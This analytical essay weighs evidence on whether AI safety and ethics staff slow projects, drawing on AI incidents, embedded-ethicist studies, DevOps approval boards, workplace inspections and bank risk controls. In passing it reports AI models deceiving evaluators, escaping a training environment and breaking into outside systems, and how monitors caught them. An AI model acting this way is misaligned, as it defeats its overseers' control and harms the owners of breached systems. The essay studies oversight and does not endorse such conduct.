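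The images have several possible causes too. Musk wanted fewer restrictions, X had laid off half of an engineering team that worked partly on trust and safety, and Grok could post its pictures directly on a large social network. A bigger safety team might have caught the problem, but Musk might have overruled that team. His dislike of restrictions may have led to both the images and the small size of xAI's safety team.

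Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Gold that suitable safeguards already existed but had drawbacks, including slower responses. A company unwilling to accept those drawbacks won't gain much from hiring people to recommend the safeguards. After the scandal xAI did advertise for safety staff, including someone to build models that detect abuse, so its managers apparently thought they had too few.

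### Early signs that came to nothing

| Failure | Early sign | Main response | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Testers' unease before the launch on April 24, 2025 | New instructions to the model, April 27 | At least 3 days |
| Hugging Face breach | Unauthorised internet use, late May 2026 | OpenAI began stopping the tests, July 19 | About 8 weeks |
| Grok images | Complaints from users on X, June 2025 | Limits on the image tools, January 2026 | About 7 months |

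If these cases are typical, a company would prevent more failures by making sure somebody acts on the warnings it already gets than by hiring more people to give warnings.

But the cases may not be typical. After a failure, investigators search old messages for anyone who expected it, and in a large company they can usually find someone. Nobody makes the same search after a successful launch, so we seldom hear about warnings that were wrong or that managers acted on.

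### Counting failures that did not happen

When safety staff stop a fault before release, there is usually no scandal, lawsuit or newspaper article. The public failures at their companies are the ones they did not prevent, so a list of those failures makes safety staff look useless, however many others they stopped.

Suppose that N serious faults would get out if a company had no safety staff, and that the staff stop a share s of them. The number of failures that still happen is:

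**F = N(1 − s)**

If outsiders count nine failures, the staff could have stopped one fault out of 10, or 81 out of 90. The public record would be the same in both cases.

Outsiders hear of a few faults that companies catch in time, such as the deception that led OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra. Safety teams could publish longer lists of the faults they find, but these would probably overstate the teams' effect, because some of the faults would have turned out to be harmless and engineers would have found others themselves.

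F is also uncertain, because companies don't notice every failure. Anthropic found three cases of its own models breaking into outside systems only when it went looking after the Hugging Face breach. A company that never looked would appear to have a better record.

The public databases can't fix this, because they depend heavily on the news. OECD's *xAI's Grok Chatbot Generates Harmful Content Amid Lax Safety Controls* (2026), an entry in an international monitor of AI incidents, classifies the case from a press article. The AI Incident Database holds a press report that the Pentagon's responsible-AI team had circulated internal memos about Grok's safety problems, which outsiders know about because people talked to a reporter. Neither entry includes a count of the releases that went well, which is needed to calculate p.

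### What companies could record

A company could estimate the effect of its safety staff from records that it mostly has already. It would need to list every release, including minor updates and cancelled ones, and log four things for each serious fault:

- when the fault appeared and when somebody noticed it
- who found it: safety staff, engineers, an automatic test or a user
- what managers did about the warning
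- how many weeks the repair took, and how many projects it delayed

It should also log false alarms, because without that record nobody can tell whether OpenAI was foolish to ignore its GPT-4o testers or just unlucky. The people who judge how serious a fault was shouldn't know who found it, since safety staff may overrate their own discoveries and engineers may play them down.

Even a perfect log leaves out the faults that nobody found, but there is a standard way to estimate their number. Two groups test the same model without talking to each other. If the first group finds n₁ faults, the second finds n₂, and m faults are on both lists, then the estimated total is:

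**N = n₁n₂/m**

Suppose a company's safety staff find 30 faults and outside testers find 20, including 12 that the staff also found. The estimated total is 30 × 20 / 12 = 50. The two groups found 38 different faults, so about 12 remain hidden. The true number is probably higher, because both groups tend to find the obvious faults, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate.

A more direct method is to plant faults. A company could put 20 known faults into test versions of a model, then have its safety staff and an equal number of engineers search for them separately for the same number of hours. If the safety staff found 15 and the engineers found 9, the specialists' advantage would be 30 percentage points, at least for faults of that kind. This would be a fairly cheap way to test Musk's view that engineers can do the job themselves. It would not cover faults that nobody has thought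 of, and it would measure only whether people find faults, not whether the company acts on what they find, which was also necessary in all three cases.

Companies could also run their current monitors on old records, as OpenAI did after the breach. To avoid the benefit of hindsight, they should use incidents that nobody studied while building the monitor, and they should include ordinary work to measure false alarms. Comparing response times across incidents would help too. When another OpenAI model got out of its training environment in September 2026, the company's monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes, whereas similar behaviour had continued for weeks in the spring and summer. This is encouraging, but it is only one case, and OpenAI had changed its security as well as its monitoring.

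Someone outside the company would have to check the records. X has filed three annual risk reports under EU law, and none of them assessed Grok, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material on X as a "low risk item". An auditor who chose releases at random and read the full log for each would be much harder to mislead.

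## Studies of ethics staff inside technical teams

Safety staff's work often has results that outsiders can examine, such as a training method or a cancelled release. Ethics staff mostly ask questions and give advice, so their effect on a project is harder to judge. A few researchers have studied this by joining technical teams or by interviewing people who do ethics work at technology companies.

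The closest thing to an experiment is Socio-Technical Integration Research (STIR), a method that Erik Fisher developed in an engineering laboratory at the University of Colorado. A social scientist or humanist joins a laboratory for about 12 weeks and questions its researchers about technical decisions as they make them. The best-documented studies took place in nanotechnology and biology laboratories, not AI companies. But they can test much the same complaint, because someone who isn't an engineer takes up engineers' time with questions about society.

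### How STIR works

The visitor, whom Fisher calls an "embedded humanist", normally meets each researcher once a week. Their conversation follows a grid with four parts, which Yaddanapudi, Fisher and Hahn (2026), in *Enhancing translation capacities of COVID-19 researchers through interdisciplinary collaboration*, define roughly as follows:

- The opportunity is a decision that the researcher has to make soon.
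- The considerations are the things that bear on it.
- The alternatives are the different ways of dealing with it.
- The outcomes are the likeliest choices and what could follow from them.

Suppose a researcher is choosing a solvent and thinking only about price and purity. The humanist asks what else matters. The researcher mentions disposal, which brings a less toxic solvent to mind, and they go through the grid again with that option included.

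Fisher calls the underlying theory "midstream modulation". The midstream is the research itself, which comes between funding a project and using its results. At first, researchers don't notice some of the influences on their decisions. The questions are meant to make them notice these influences, and perhaps then change a decision deliberately. The humanist checks whether this has happened by asking the same interview questions before and after the 12 weeks and comparing the answers.

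The humanist is supposed to draw out the researcher's own ideas without recommending any. Yaddanapudi and colleagues say the protocol keeps the humanist's values and suggestions out of the conversation. That claim seems too strong, because the humanist still chooses what to ask.

A STIR visitor works inside the team, like an embedded specialist, but has no more power than an adviser and leaves after about three months. STIR is therefore a fair test of how asking questions early can affect a project, but a much weaker test of a permanent ethics department.

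### The pilot in Colorado

In the 2006 pilot, Fisher met with three graduate engineers over 12 weeks to question them. *Nanotechnology and society*, a summary of the study, reports that the meetings added value to the research and did not hamper it. Fisher did not try to change the engineers' decisions, but one engineer changed several.

Fisher's slides *Laboratory Engagements* (2008) list what that engineer changed. The engineer wanted to grow carbon nanotubes inside a quartz fibre and at first could think of only one catalyst, ferrocene, which failed. A magnetic liquid called ferrofluid came up as an alternative during the discussions, and it worked well enough to appear in a doctoral dissertation the following year. The engineer also changed the experimental set-up and the method of disposing of materials, and wrote some safety rules. Fisher credits the discussions with salvaging a research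 project.

Not all the engineers had welcomed him. Early objections included "it's not our job" and "It will only make us safer". Two of the three moved from resistance to support. Fisher also acknowledges some drawbacks in his early laboratory studies, including that talk of risks temporarily made scientists less optimistic, but he judged the result a net gain.

However, he was judging his own method, and his co-author on the pilot, Roop Mahajan, directed the laboratory. With three engineers and no comparison group, it is also impossible to know how soon the engineer whose experiment failed would have thought of ferrofluid on their own.

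### Eight students in Delft and Arizona

In Fisher's next project, ten doctoral students each carried out two laboratory studies, and the method later spread to more than 30 university and company laboratories. One of the ten, Daan Schuurbiers, worked with molecular biologists at Delft University of Technology in 2008 and Arizona State University in 2009. *What happens in the Lab* (Schuurbiers, 2011) describes a study of eight PhD students. Schuurbiers spent 8 to 12 hours a week in the laboratories and met four of the students regularly. The other four were controls and gave interviews only at the beginning and end.

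Some of Schuurbiers's questions were purely about efficiency. He noticed one student repeatedly preparing small amounts of the same solution and asked whether a bigger batch would save time. He suggested to another that there might be a quicker way to look for a chemical that cells use to communicate, and the student agreed that it "might be the way to go" since the current experiment wasn't working. The same student saw from a diagram of his project how many lines of research he had taken on, and decided he had to drop some. But Schuurbiers says the students had often already thought of the alternatives he suggested.

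He had more effect on safety. Several researchers wore gloves to protect themselves from a toxic chemical, then opened cupboards with the same gloves on. Hardly anyone wore a lab coat. When he mentioned these lapses at a group meeting, an argument broke out. Within days several people had started wearing their coats again, which the laboratory's rules had not got them to do.

Schuurbiers saw no changes result from other conversations. One student had to put either a human or a mouse gene into a micro-organism, and had discussed only technical points with his supervisors. He told Schuurbiers that he had also been uneasy about using human DNA, and they then discussed public concerns about genetic modification and different ethical theories. Schuurbiers values such conversations for the reflection itself, which is reasonable for a university, but a manager with a deadline would probably consider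 them lost time.

The four controls could have made this the strongest of the STIR studies, but the paper doesn't compare the two groups' progress. Groups of four are too small for a reliable comparison anyway. If similar students' finishing times had a standard deviation of two weeks, the true difference between the groups would have to be nearly five weeks for the study to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the usual significance level.

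### Five researchers at DSM

Companies may be less patient with visitors than universities are. *Midstream Modulation in Biotechnology Industry* (Flipse, van der Sanden and Osseweijer, 2012) reports on the method's use at DSM, a Dutch company with more than 22,000 employees. DSM assigned the study five researchers who were developing a process that uses microbes to make a product usually derived from petroleum. All five were free to refuse but agreed to take part.

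Flipse interviewed each of them 12 times between October 2009 and early 2010. He added economic questions to the grid because company researchers must weigh economic factors as well as technical and social ones when they choose a method.

The best-documented change concerns the project's lead geneticist, whom DSM's business department had stopped from presenting a poster at a conference because it didn't want to reveal the technology. He had wanted to share the results for the sake of science. Over the following weeks he came to understand the company's position and developed a different argument, that DSM needed to convince the market its process was greener than a rival one. By January he had permission to speak. But it isn't clear how much the interviews contributed, because Flipse had also raised the matter with the executives.

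One of the other four said that the meetings took time but that "you also win time back in other parts of the project", because he focused better on what he should be doing. Another said that he usually followed his intuition under time pressure, and that the questions made him consider more alternatives. Before the study, four of the five saw the meetings as additional to their work. Afterwards all five accepted them as part of it, although one doubted that everybody would.

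This is the most direct evidence in any of these studies that an ethics specialist can save engineers time, but it is one person's impression. Flipse and colleagues say the gain in efficiency is hard to express in money. They also accept that the researchers may have said what they thought their interviewer wanted to hear, or enjoyed the attention. DSM's managers agreed that the study had helped individuals but had hoped for a more obvious benefit to the company.

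### What the meetings cost

The DSM meetings took about 12 hours of each researcher's time, which would be 2.5 per cent of 12 full working weeks. A fairly modest improvement in planning could save that much time. The visitor's time costs more. Dutch research funders supported the DSM study, but a company that created such a post would have to pay for it.

Suppose the programme employs a humanist full-time for 12 weeks, or 480 hours. With five researchers, it takes 540 hours in all, so each researcher has to save 108 hours, or 2.7 weeks, for it to break even. That is implausible for most people. With 20 researchers, the total is 720 hours, and each has to save 36 hours. The programme could also save that much time by keeping one researcher out of an 18-week dead end. The nanotube experiment suggests that this can happen, but nobody knows how often.

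In *STIR*, a progress report on the twenty studies, Fisher and Guston (2012) describe a visitor asking a researcher how his laboratory got rid of nanomaterials. The researcher called the discussion "a waste of time" because it seemed to slow his research without a clear benefit. Soon afterwards, he stopped putting nanomaterials in the municipal rubbish and held a meeting on whether to treat them as hazardous waste, but the group couldn't decide.

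His complaint and his change of mind are compatible. The discussion probably did slow his research, but any benefit went to people who live near the rubbish tip, so a measure of the laboratory's output would show only the delay.

### Who takes part and who reports the results

| Study | Completed the meetings | Comparison group | Example of a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado pilot, 2006 | 3 | None | New catalyst |
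| Schuurbiers | 4 | 4 students, interviews only | Lab coats back in use |
| Flipse and colleagues | 5 | None | New case for speaking at a conference |
| Yaddanapudi and colleagues | 4 of 5 | None | Project money shared out differently |

Only 16 people completed the meetings across these four studies. The main results are changes in what participants said about their work and examples of decisions they changed. None of the studies compared how long projects took or how much the researchers produced.

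The laboratories had also agreed to take a visitor, so they were probably more open to the idea than most. Schuurbiers points out that the visitor is a guest who depends on the hosts' goodwill and can't press a criticism far enough to spoil the relationship. A company's ethics specialist sometimes has to press a criticism that far.

In the newest study, Yaddanapudi and colleagues recruited five early-career scientists from a large German COVID-19 project. One left after five weeks because of time constraints, and the published results leave out that person's data. Results can therefore miss people who find that the meetings take too much time, though their experience is especially relevant to whether ethics work slows research.

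Among the four who stayed, one looked for ways to make a product cheaper and another redistributed some of the project's money. A third said at first that presenting results to the public would mean less time in the laboratory, but by the last week was planning to take part in an open day. Yaddanapudi and colleagues treat this as a change in behaviour, although it was still a plan and the open day would also take time away from the laboratory.

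A year and a half after Schuurbiers left, the director of his Arizona laboratory told Fisher and Guston's project that only some of the changes had lasted. He thought a change lasted only if it was connected with what the student already wanted from the research. If he was right, a company can't expect a short visit to make its engineers care about a problem unrelated to their own goals.

### Whether the visitor has to be an ethicist

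Explaining a problem aloud to someone who doesn't understand it often helps people solve it. Programmers sometimes do this with a rubber duck. The benefits that STIR researchers report could therefore come from having any curious outsider in the room.

One of Schuurbiers's students found an error in a calculation while reviewing his work. Schuurbiers asked whether their meetings had helped. The student said that they forced him to think, but that preparing a talk for an ordinary work meeting had done the same. On this account, an engineer from another team could have replaced the ethicist, and might have made better technical suggestions.

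An engineer would probably have been less likely to ask about the gloves, the rubbish or the human gene. Researchers see these things every day, and many of the STIR visitors heard at first that laboratory work involved no decisions or politics. One laboratory director told his visitor, half-jokingly, "you make us think about things we are not supposed to think about". Most of the time savings probably come from the regular questioning, while the safety and social changes probably depend more on who asks the questions. A study could test this by giving some researchers a weekly hour with an engineer from another department and others a weekly hour with a humanist.

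### Ethics staff at AI companies

Ethics staff in AI companies have a harder job than Fisher's visitors because they are supposed to change the product, and the engineers they need to talk to haven't necessarily agreed to take part. The main studies of ethics staff rely on interviews.

Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed 26 people in industry whose work included fairness or other parts of responsible AI. The interviewees most often described companies where nobody was clearly accountable for such problems and decision-makers acted only under outside pressure. The incentives also worked against them, because a company that rewards growth and quick releases gives a product manager little reason to wait for a fairness test.

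If a company acts only after outside criticism, its ethics staff join the work late. This can make them look slower than they are, because a late review can't run alongside the engineers' other work. The engineers see ethics staff holding up a finished product, although much of the delay comes from involving them so late.

Three years later, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed another 26 people for *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024). All were based in the United States and had worked on AI ethics at technology companies within the previous three years. They included software engineers, product managers and researchers. By then, staff at some companies had made ethics work more routine by adding steps to the release process and introducing standard documents and tools that several teams could reuse.

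Even so, these practices often failed to change the products. Ethics staff had no authority over products, so they had to persuade the product teams. They built informal relationships, relied on support from senior managers, and argued with the teams over features and release dates. Those arguments were hard to win when they were about harms that had not happened yet.

Ethics staff had more success arguing that a regulator might object or that a problem made the product worse. These arguments are sensible, but they cover only some of the possible harms. A speech system that misunderstands customers with certain accents is a poor product, so its engineers have a reason to fix it. If a product works well for its customers but harms other people without breaking the law, ethics staff have fewer arguments that a product team will listen to. Ahlawat and colleagues call the result "minimum viable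 ethics", after the minimum viable product, the simplest version that a company can usefully release.

Powerless ethics staff can win mainly when their advice reduces legal risk or improves the product, so the advice that companies follow may be fairly good for business. Companies can most easily ignore advice that would cost them money to protect other people. Giving ethics staff more power could therefore make them both more useful to the public and slower from the company's point of view. Participants at a workshop that Rakova and colleagues held on their early results recommended giving veto power to people at several levels of a company.

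*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) is also based on interviews with technology workers whose job was to bring ethics into products. These workers struggled to get attention in companies organised around product launches. Managers set numerical goals, but it is hard to quantify how fair or harmful a product is. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships the workers relied on to persuade people.

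People who raised a problem therefore took a personal risk, especially if they came from marginalised groups. If they prevented a harm, the only visible result might be a delay. They could also lose their jobs, as Microsoft and Meta both broke up ethics teams in 2023.

### How far to trust the interviews

In all three studies, specialists had titles and procedures but often couldn't change the product, which supports part of Musk's argument. The studies don't support his conclusion that companies should do without such specialists, because a company could provide the authority, early involvement and managers' support that the interviewees lacked.

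These studies give less support to the claim that ethics staff slow projects, since staff without power mostly take up engineers' time with documents and meetings. Ahlawat and colleagues cite research on privacy staff, a similar group, which found that companies produced extensive paperwork without protecting customers much better. If AI ethics work follows the same pattern, engineers will spend hours on paperwork that achieves little.

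The interviews can't show how many hours were involved, because the researchers mainly spoke to people who do ethics work. The product engineers who filled in the forms might have described the same disputes differently. Ethics staff have an interest in believing that they need more authority, though engineers may also be biased because they want fewer meetings. The accounts could still be true. Separate groups of researchers heard similar complaints about incentives and lack of power, so the problems were unlikely to be peculiar to one company.

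These studies also describe an earlier period. The first appeared before ChatGPT, and all of them appeared before OpenAI decided in 2026 to pause training and to cancel a model that did badly on alignment tests. Those decisions show that test results can now hold back a product. But they concerned hacking ability, deception and loss of control, which are mainly matters for safety staff, so they are little evidence that people who work on fairness or privacy have gained the same influence.

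Some AI projects now bring ethicists in earlier. *Embedded Ethics in Practice* (2024) describes a method for research on AI in healthcare, in which ethicists or social scientists attend a team's regular meetings and, where possible, work alongside it. They learn the technical details and raise problems while the team can still change its design. The method resembles STIR, but the visitor is more active. The reported benefit is again greater sensitivity to ethical problems, which is useful but doesn't show whether the team finished sooner.

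### Surveys that link responsible AI to business results

Company surveys appear to offer the figures that interviews lack. Consulting firms such as EY and PwC have asked executives about their responsible AI programmes and reported that many link the programmes to better business results. Because both firms also sell advice on responsible AI, there is reason to check how they worded the questions and which results they chose to publish, though their commercial interest doesn't prove the figures wrong.

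A more basic problem is that the executives are rating their own decisions, and someone who has spent a large budget on a programme will be reluctant to say it achieved nothing. Most also can't know what their revenue would have been without the programme, so their answers are opinions even when the survey reports them as exact percentages.

Surveys that compare companies instead of asking for opinions have the confounding problem described earlier, since richer companies can afford more ethics staff. An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose there are 100 rich companies and 100 poor ones, and ethics programmes make no difference to whether a product is on time.

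| | Companies | With a programme | Products on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | 100 | 80 | 60% |
| Poor | 100 | 20 | 30% |

Of the 100 companies with an ethics programme, 48 rich ones and 6 poor ones release on time, or 54 per cent. Of the 100 without one, 12 rich ones and 24 poor ones do, or 36 per cent. In a survey, companies with programmes would appear one and a half times as likely to release on time, even though the programmes had no effect. Comparing rich companies only with other rich companies would remove the difference in this example, but real companies also differ in ways that nobody has measured, such as how well their managers plan.

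Surveys that count incidents can instead be biased against ethics staff, because companies with such staff notice more incidents and may have hired the staff after a scandal.

Surveys would be more informative if they collected records from product engineers instead of opinions from executives. Judging by the interviews, the most important records would show when the ethics specialist joined the project, how many hours the engineers spent on reviews, which decisions changed, and whether anyone had the authority to insist. There is good evidence about how ethics staff work and why product teams often ignore them, but without such records there is no reliable estimate of whether ethics staff raise or lower a project's output.

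## Evidence from safety and approval roles in other industries

AI companies haven't published the records that would show how much time their safety staff add to projects or save, but researchers have studied similar roles in other fields. Some surveyed software teams that need an outside board's approval, some compared banks with strong and weak risk managers, and others followed workplaces picked at random for safety inspections. Only the inspection study used random assignment, so it is the best evidence here about cause and effect.

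### Approval boards in software companies

Many software companies have a change advisory board, a group of managers and specialists from outside the team who approve important changes before they go live. DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research programme that became part of Google Cloud in 2018, tested whether such boards help. For DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2019), researchers asked almost 1,000 people, mostly engineers and managers, about the main product they worked on. They used four measures and sorted the answers into groups by statistical similarity:

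| Measure | Meaning | Low performers | Elite performers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead time | From finished code to code in use | 1 to 6 months | Less than a day |
| Deployment frequency | How often changes go live | Every 1 to 6 months | Several times a day |
| Change failure rate | Share of changes that need a repair | 46–60% | 0–15% |
| Time to restore service | From a fault to a working product | 1 week to 1 month | Less than an hour |

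Lead time includes any wait for approval, so it covers d in the earlier formula along with other delays. The change failure rate is close to p, and the time to restore service is close to R.

Respondents whose organisations required a board or senior manager to approve significant changes were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers. The researchers also tested whether these organisations had a lower failure rate, the usual reason for having a board, and found no evidence that they did.

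Most teams with boards were probably not low performers, despite the ratio of 2.6, because only 12 per cent of all respondents were. If half of all respondents had needed outside approval (an invented figure), about 17 per cent of those who needed it would have been low performers, against 7 per cent of the rest. The ratio also doesn't show how long boards delay a change, because the low-performing group depends on all four measures.

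DORA attributes this to engineers saving up their changes when they need approval. If a board meets once a month, a team has little reason to release changes one at a time. If each change has a 2 per cent chance of containing a fault, a release of 50 changes has a 64 per cent chance of containing at least one, and the engineers have to work out which change is responsible. If they released the changes separately, they would make as many mistakes on average but could trace and reverse each one more easily. OpenAI had this kind of problem with its sycophantic GPT-4o update, which combined several changes.

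### Why the survey can't show that boards cause delay

DORA's researchers point out that organisations often add approvals after releases go wrong. This weakens their evidence, because failures can lead companies to set up approval boards. Suppose a company with a failure rate of 20 per cent sets up a board, and the rate falls to 10 per cent. If similar companies without boards also have a rate of 10 per cent, a survey taken then will show no connection between boards and failures, even though the board halved the company's failure rate.

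Size could also explain part of the result. People at organisations with more than 5,000 employees reported worse performance, which DORA attributes to heavy controls and to systems so closely connected that teams can't change one part alone. Large, old companies tend to have both, so a survey can't easily separate their effects.

Both measures in the correlation also came from the same respondents, so an engineer who resents the board may overestimate how long changes take. Toby Weston, who helped run DORA's survey at Deutsche Bank, warns in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* that experienced teams may judge themselves more harshly than weaker ones do. DORA found its respondents through mailing lists, social media and people's own contacts, so most were probably already familiar with DevOps, a way of working that favours quick, frequent releases.

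The 2019 report is also unclear about DORA's earlier research. One sentence says heavy approval was "negatively correlated" with failure rates in 2014, which would mean that teams with approval boards had fewer failures. The next paragraph says earlier research is consistent with there being no such benefit. The first sentence is probably a mistake, because a 2018 book by leaders of the programme, quoted in Team Topologies, reports no correlation between outside approval and failure rates. The book also calls outside approval worse than no approval process, which is too strong a conclusion to draw from correlations.

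The survey is therefore decent evidence that boards are correlated with slow delivery, but weak evidence that abolishing a board would speed a company up. It is even weaker evidence on whether boards prevent failures.

### What DORA recommends instead

DORA recommends that another engineer on the team review each change while the work is going on, and that automatic tests catch faults soon afterwards. The engineer's review satisfies the common legal requirement that nobody approves their own work. DORA's current guidance, which still relies on the 2019 survey, also advises teams to identify risky changes early and examine them more closely. It keeps a role for boards in coordinating teams and deciding when to accept more business risk for an earlier release.

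Explaining the rules may also help. Respondents who understood how to get a change approved, and were confident of a timely answer, were 1.8 times as likely to be elite performers. This finding has the same weaknesses as the result on boards, but clearer instructions take very little effort to try.

Later surveys covered security work, which is closer to what AI safety staff do. DORA's *2022 Accelerate State of DevOps Report* examined controls that prevent tampering with the outside code a product depends on. These controls were associated with better software delivery in teams that already merged and tested their changes automatically, but in other teams security and delivery seemed to conflict. The same safeguard might therefore slow one team and help another, depending on how much of the checking can be automated.

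DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), based on a new survey of nearly 5,000 people, found that teams using more AI released changes faster but had more failures and repairs. DORA has added a fifth measure, the share of releases that are unplanned repairs. DORA (2026) still separates speed from instability, and InfoQ (2026) reports that DORA recommends investing in automatic testing and small releases.

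Faster coding makes a slow board more of a problem. In the queue described earlier, a board that can review five changes a week takes an average of one week to decide when four arrive each week. If AI tools increase the number of changes by 20 per cent, to 4.8 a week, the average rises to five weeks.

The 2025 survey also gives mixed evidence on DORA's view that the trade-off between speed and stability is "a myth". About 40 per cent of respondents were in groups that did well on both. But another 15 per cent worked slowly and had stable systems and good products, so some teams may be sensibly trading speed for care. A further 17 per cent were "constrained by process". They had stable systems but reported high burnout and produced little of value. Their procedures may have contributed to the stability, though more than half of all respondents had stable systems without being constrained in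 this way.

### Boards that almost always approve

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) analysed over a million technology changes that a sample of financial firms made in 2019, which gave it better data than a survey would. It also used questionnaires and workshops. According to the FCA's announcement, failed changes caused about a quarter of the firms' high-severity incidents.

Change boards approved over 90 per cent of the major changes they reviewed, and at some firms the board didn't reject a single change all year. The FCA questioned whether the boards were an effective check. Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change* (2021) reports the FCA's suggestion that they work more like "flight control", scheduling changes instead of judging whether they are safe. Most firms were still confident they could assess major changes. The law firm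 Osborne Clarke thinks they were probably overconfident.

A board can be useful even if it approves nearly every change. About 3.8 per cent of major changes caused an incident, according to Out-Law's *New FCA report highlights technology change risk to consumers*, so even a perfect board would have approved most of them. A board may also prevent failures without rejecting anything, if engineers fix weak proposals before the meeting because they expect hard questions.

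The boards that rejected nothing are harder to defend. Figures in Out-Law's article imply that the sample had roughly 24 firms, with an average of about 2,800 major changes each. At a failure rate of 3.8 per cent, a board that reviewed all of a typical firm's major changes and rejected none would have approved more than 100 that failed in the year.

Emergency changes are a rough test of how much the usual checks achieve, because they can go ahead without the normal level of assurance (HSF Kramer, 2021). Of these changes, 1.5 per cent caused an incident, compared with 1.6 per cent of all changes. But the FCA thought that people might take more care in an emergency. Staff may also have attributed new problems to the incident they were already dealing with, which would make emergency changes look safer than they were.

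The FCA found that firms whose rules for managing changes had been in place for more than a year had fewer incidents than firms with newer rules. Firms that released changes more often also did better. These are correlations, and good management could easily explain why a firm has settled rules, modern systems and few failures. Still, they are consistent with DORA's results and suggest that the figures on boards don't justify dropping oversight altogether.

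Paperwork can be a large part of the work of getting a change approved. A Team Topologies article quotes Gus Paul of Morgan Stanley, who describes an engineer who counted 81 steps to create and approve the paperwork for one line of code. This is one engineer's count, and one of the article's three authors runs a company that sells software for this problem. Even so, 81 steps for one line of code is hard to justify, however cautious a company is.

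### Random safety inspections in California

Studies of workplace inspections usually have the same confounding problem as studies of AI safety staff. Inspectors go to dangerous workplaces, so inspected workplaces have more injuries. California's safety regulator chose some workplaces to inspect at random, which avoids this problem. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that the regulator could have chosen but didn't. It measured how each group changed over time, according to a Department of Labor document of the same title.

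Levine (2012) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the inspected workplaces had 9 per cent fewer injuries and 26 per cent lower injury compensation costs, which implies that the average injury cost about 19 per cent less. The researchers detected no effect on employment, wages, sales, credit ratings or the chance of staying in business.

This is good evidence that a check by outsiders can prevent harm without an obvious loss of output, but it doesn't show that there was no loss. The study could have missed a rise in closures that would matter a great deal to an owner. In a simple comparison of two groups of 409, a rise from 5 to 8 per cent would reach the usual significance level only about 40 per cent of the time.

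The benefit was also fairly modest. If safety staff reduced serious AI failures by the same 9 per cent, p in the earlier staffing example would fall from 0.2 to about 0.18, not to 0.1. With 15 weeks of repair for each failure, that would save about two days on average. The two percentages need not match, but the result is a reason not to assume that safety work halves the number of failures.

An inspection also takes up far less of a company's time than a permanent safety department. An inspector visits a workplace that is already running, identifies hazards and leaves. The inspector's demands are legally enforceable, so managers can't treat them as advice. The study is therefore better evidence about occasional outside checks with legal force than about specialists who work on a project every day.

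### Do less safe companies survive longer?

A much larger study, *The Tension Between Worker Safety and Organization Survival* (Pagell, Parkinson and colleagues, 2020), followed more than 100,000 organisations in Oregon over 25 years and found evidence for the opposite. Organisations that provided a safe workplace were less likely to survive and lasted for a shorter time. Those that otherwise had the best prospects, generally the older and larger ones, gained most from being unsafe.

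Organisations with injury claims were more likely to survive, but the data couldn't explain why, according to *Older, larger companies benefit from not investing in worker safety, study finds* (2020), a press release from Oregon State University. Companies that don't pay for safety may be able to charge less than their competitors. But busy companies may also have more accidents because they have more orders and longer shifts, in which case the extra business would explain both the injuries and the survival.

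Another problem with studies like this is that a company that lasts longer has more time to have an accident. Suppose every company has a 5 per cent chance of an injury claim each year, whatever its safety policy. A company that closes after two years has about a 10 per cent chance of having had a claim, while one that lasts 20 years has a 64 per cent chance. Researchers can adjust for this by comparing companies of the same age, but it is hard to remove every such difference without random assignment.

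Both studies could be right if the first safety improvements are nearly free and the last ones are very expensive. Levine and colleagues measured the effects of fixing the hazards found in a single inspection, and the first hazards found are often cheap to fix. Pagell and colleagues compared companies with and without injuries, and concluded that preventing all harm costs a company more than allowing some.

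This seems plausible for AI too. An overnight test for sycophancy takes little time, whereas proving that a model will never deceive anyone may be impossible with any amount of effort. So a company could be wrong to skip the sycophancy test even if it is right that some further safety work would slow it down.

A company's survival is also a poor measure of whether safety is worthwhile, because injured workers bear much of the harm. If Pagell and colleagues are right, market pressure won't make companies safe, which strengthens the case for safety rules.

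### Risk managers at banks

Of these examples, banks are the most like a company with a safety department, because they employ specialists to examine and limit the risks their colleagues take. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli measured how strong and independent those specialists were at large US bank holding companies, the parent companies that own banks.

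To build their index, they recorded whether each bank had a chief risk officer, whether that person was a senior executive and among the five best paid, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. They also looked at the board's risk committee, including how often it met and whether its independent members had banking experience. The index therefore measures the standing of the people in charge of risk, which a count of risk staff would miss.

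Banks that scored higher before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans during it, and their profits and share prices held up better. They also had lower tail risk, a measure of how badly a bank's shares do on their worst days. From 1995 to 2010, banks with a higher score in one year tended to have lower tail risk and higher returns on assets in the next.

The result on returns matters most for this debate. If powerful risk managers mainly obstructed their colleagues, their banks should have earned less, at least outside the crisis. Ellul and Yerramilli found no such loss on average. The period they studied included the worst banking crisis in decades, which may have favoured cautious banks. Bolder banks might have earned more over 15 quiet years, though a bank can't choose to have only quiet years.

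The main weakness is that nobody assigned chief risk officers at random. A bank with cautious directors will tend to pay its risk officer well and make fewer reckless loans, so the directors' caution could explain most of the difference. Measuring the index before the risk makes it less likely that the result reflects banks strengthening their controls after a crisis, but it doesn't remove the influence of an existing cautious culture.

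### What carries over to AI companies

DORA's advice suits changes that a team can reverse quickly. Suppose a board prevents half of the failures that would otherwise occur, so that without it the FCA's failure rate for major changes would double from 3.8 to 7.6 per cent. If the board delays every change by a week, it saves time only when the average failure takes more than 26 weeks to repair. A colleague's two-hour review that prevented just as many failures would save time if the average repair took more than about 53 hours. Most software faults take far less than 26 weeks to fix, so a slow board is a poor way to save a software team time, even if it prevents many failures.

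Some AI faults are just as easy to reverse. OpenAI took about a day to restore the previous version of GPT-4o. But xAI couldn't recall the sexualised images that people had already made and shared, and a company can't withdraw a model that thousands of people have downloaded. In the last two cases, R, the time to repair the product, is a poor measure of the damage. A wait of several weeks before release may be reasonable even if it slows the project however the delay is calculated.

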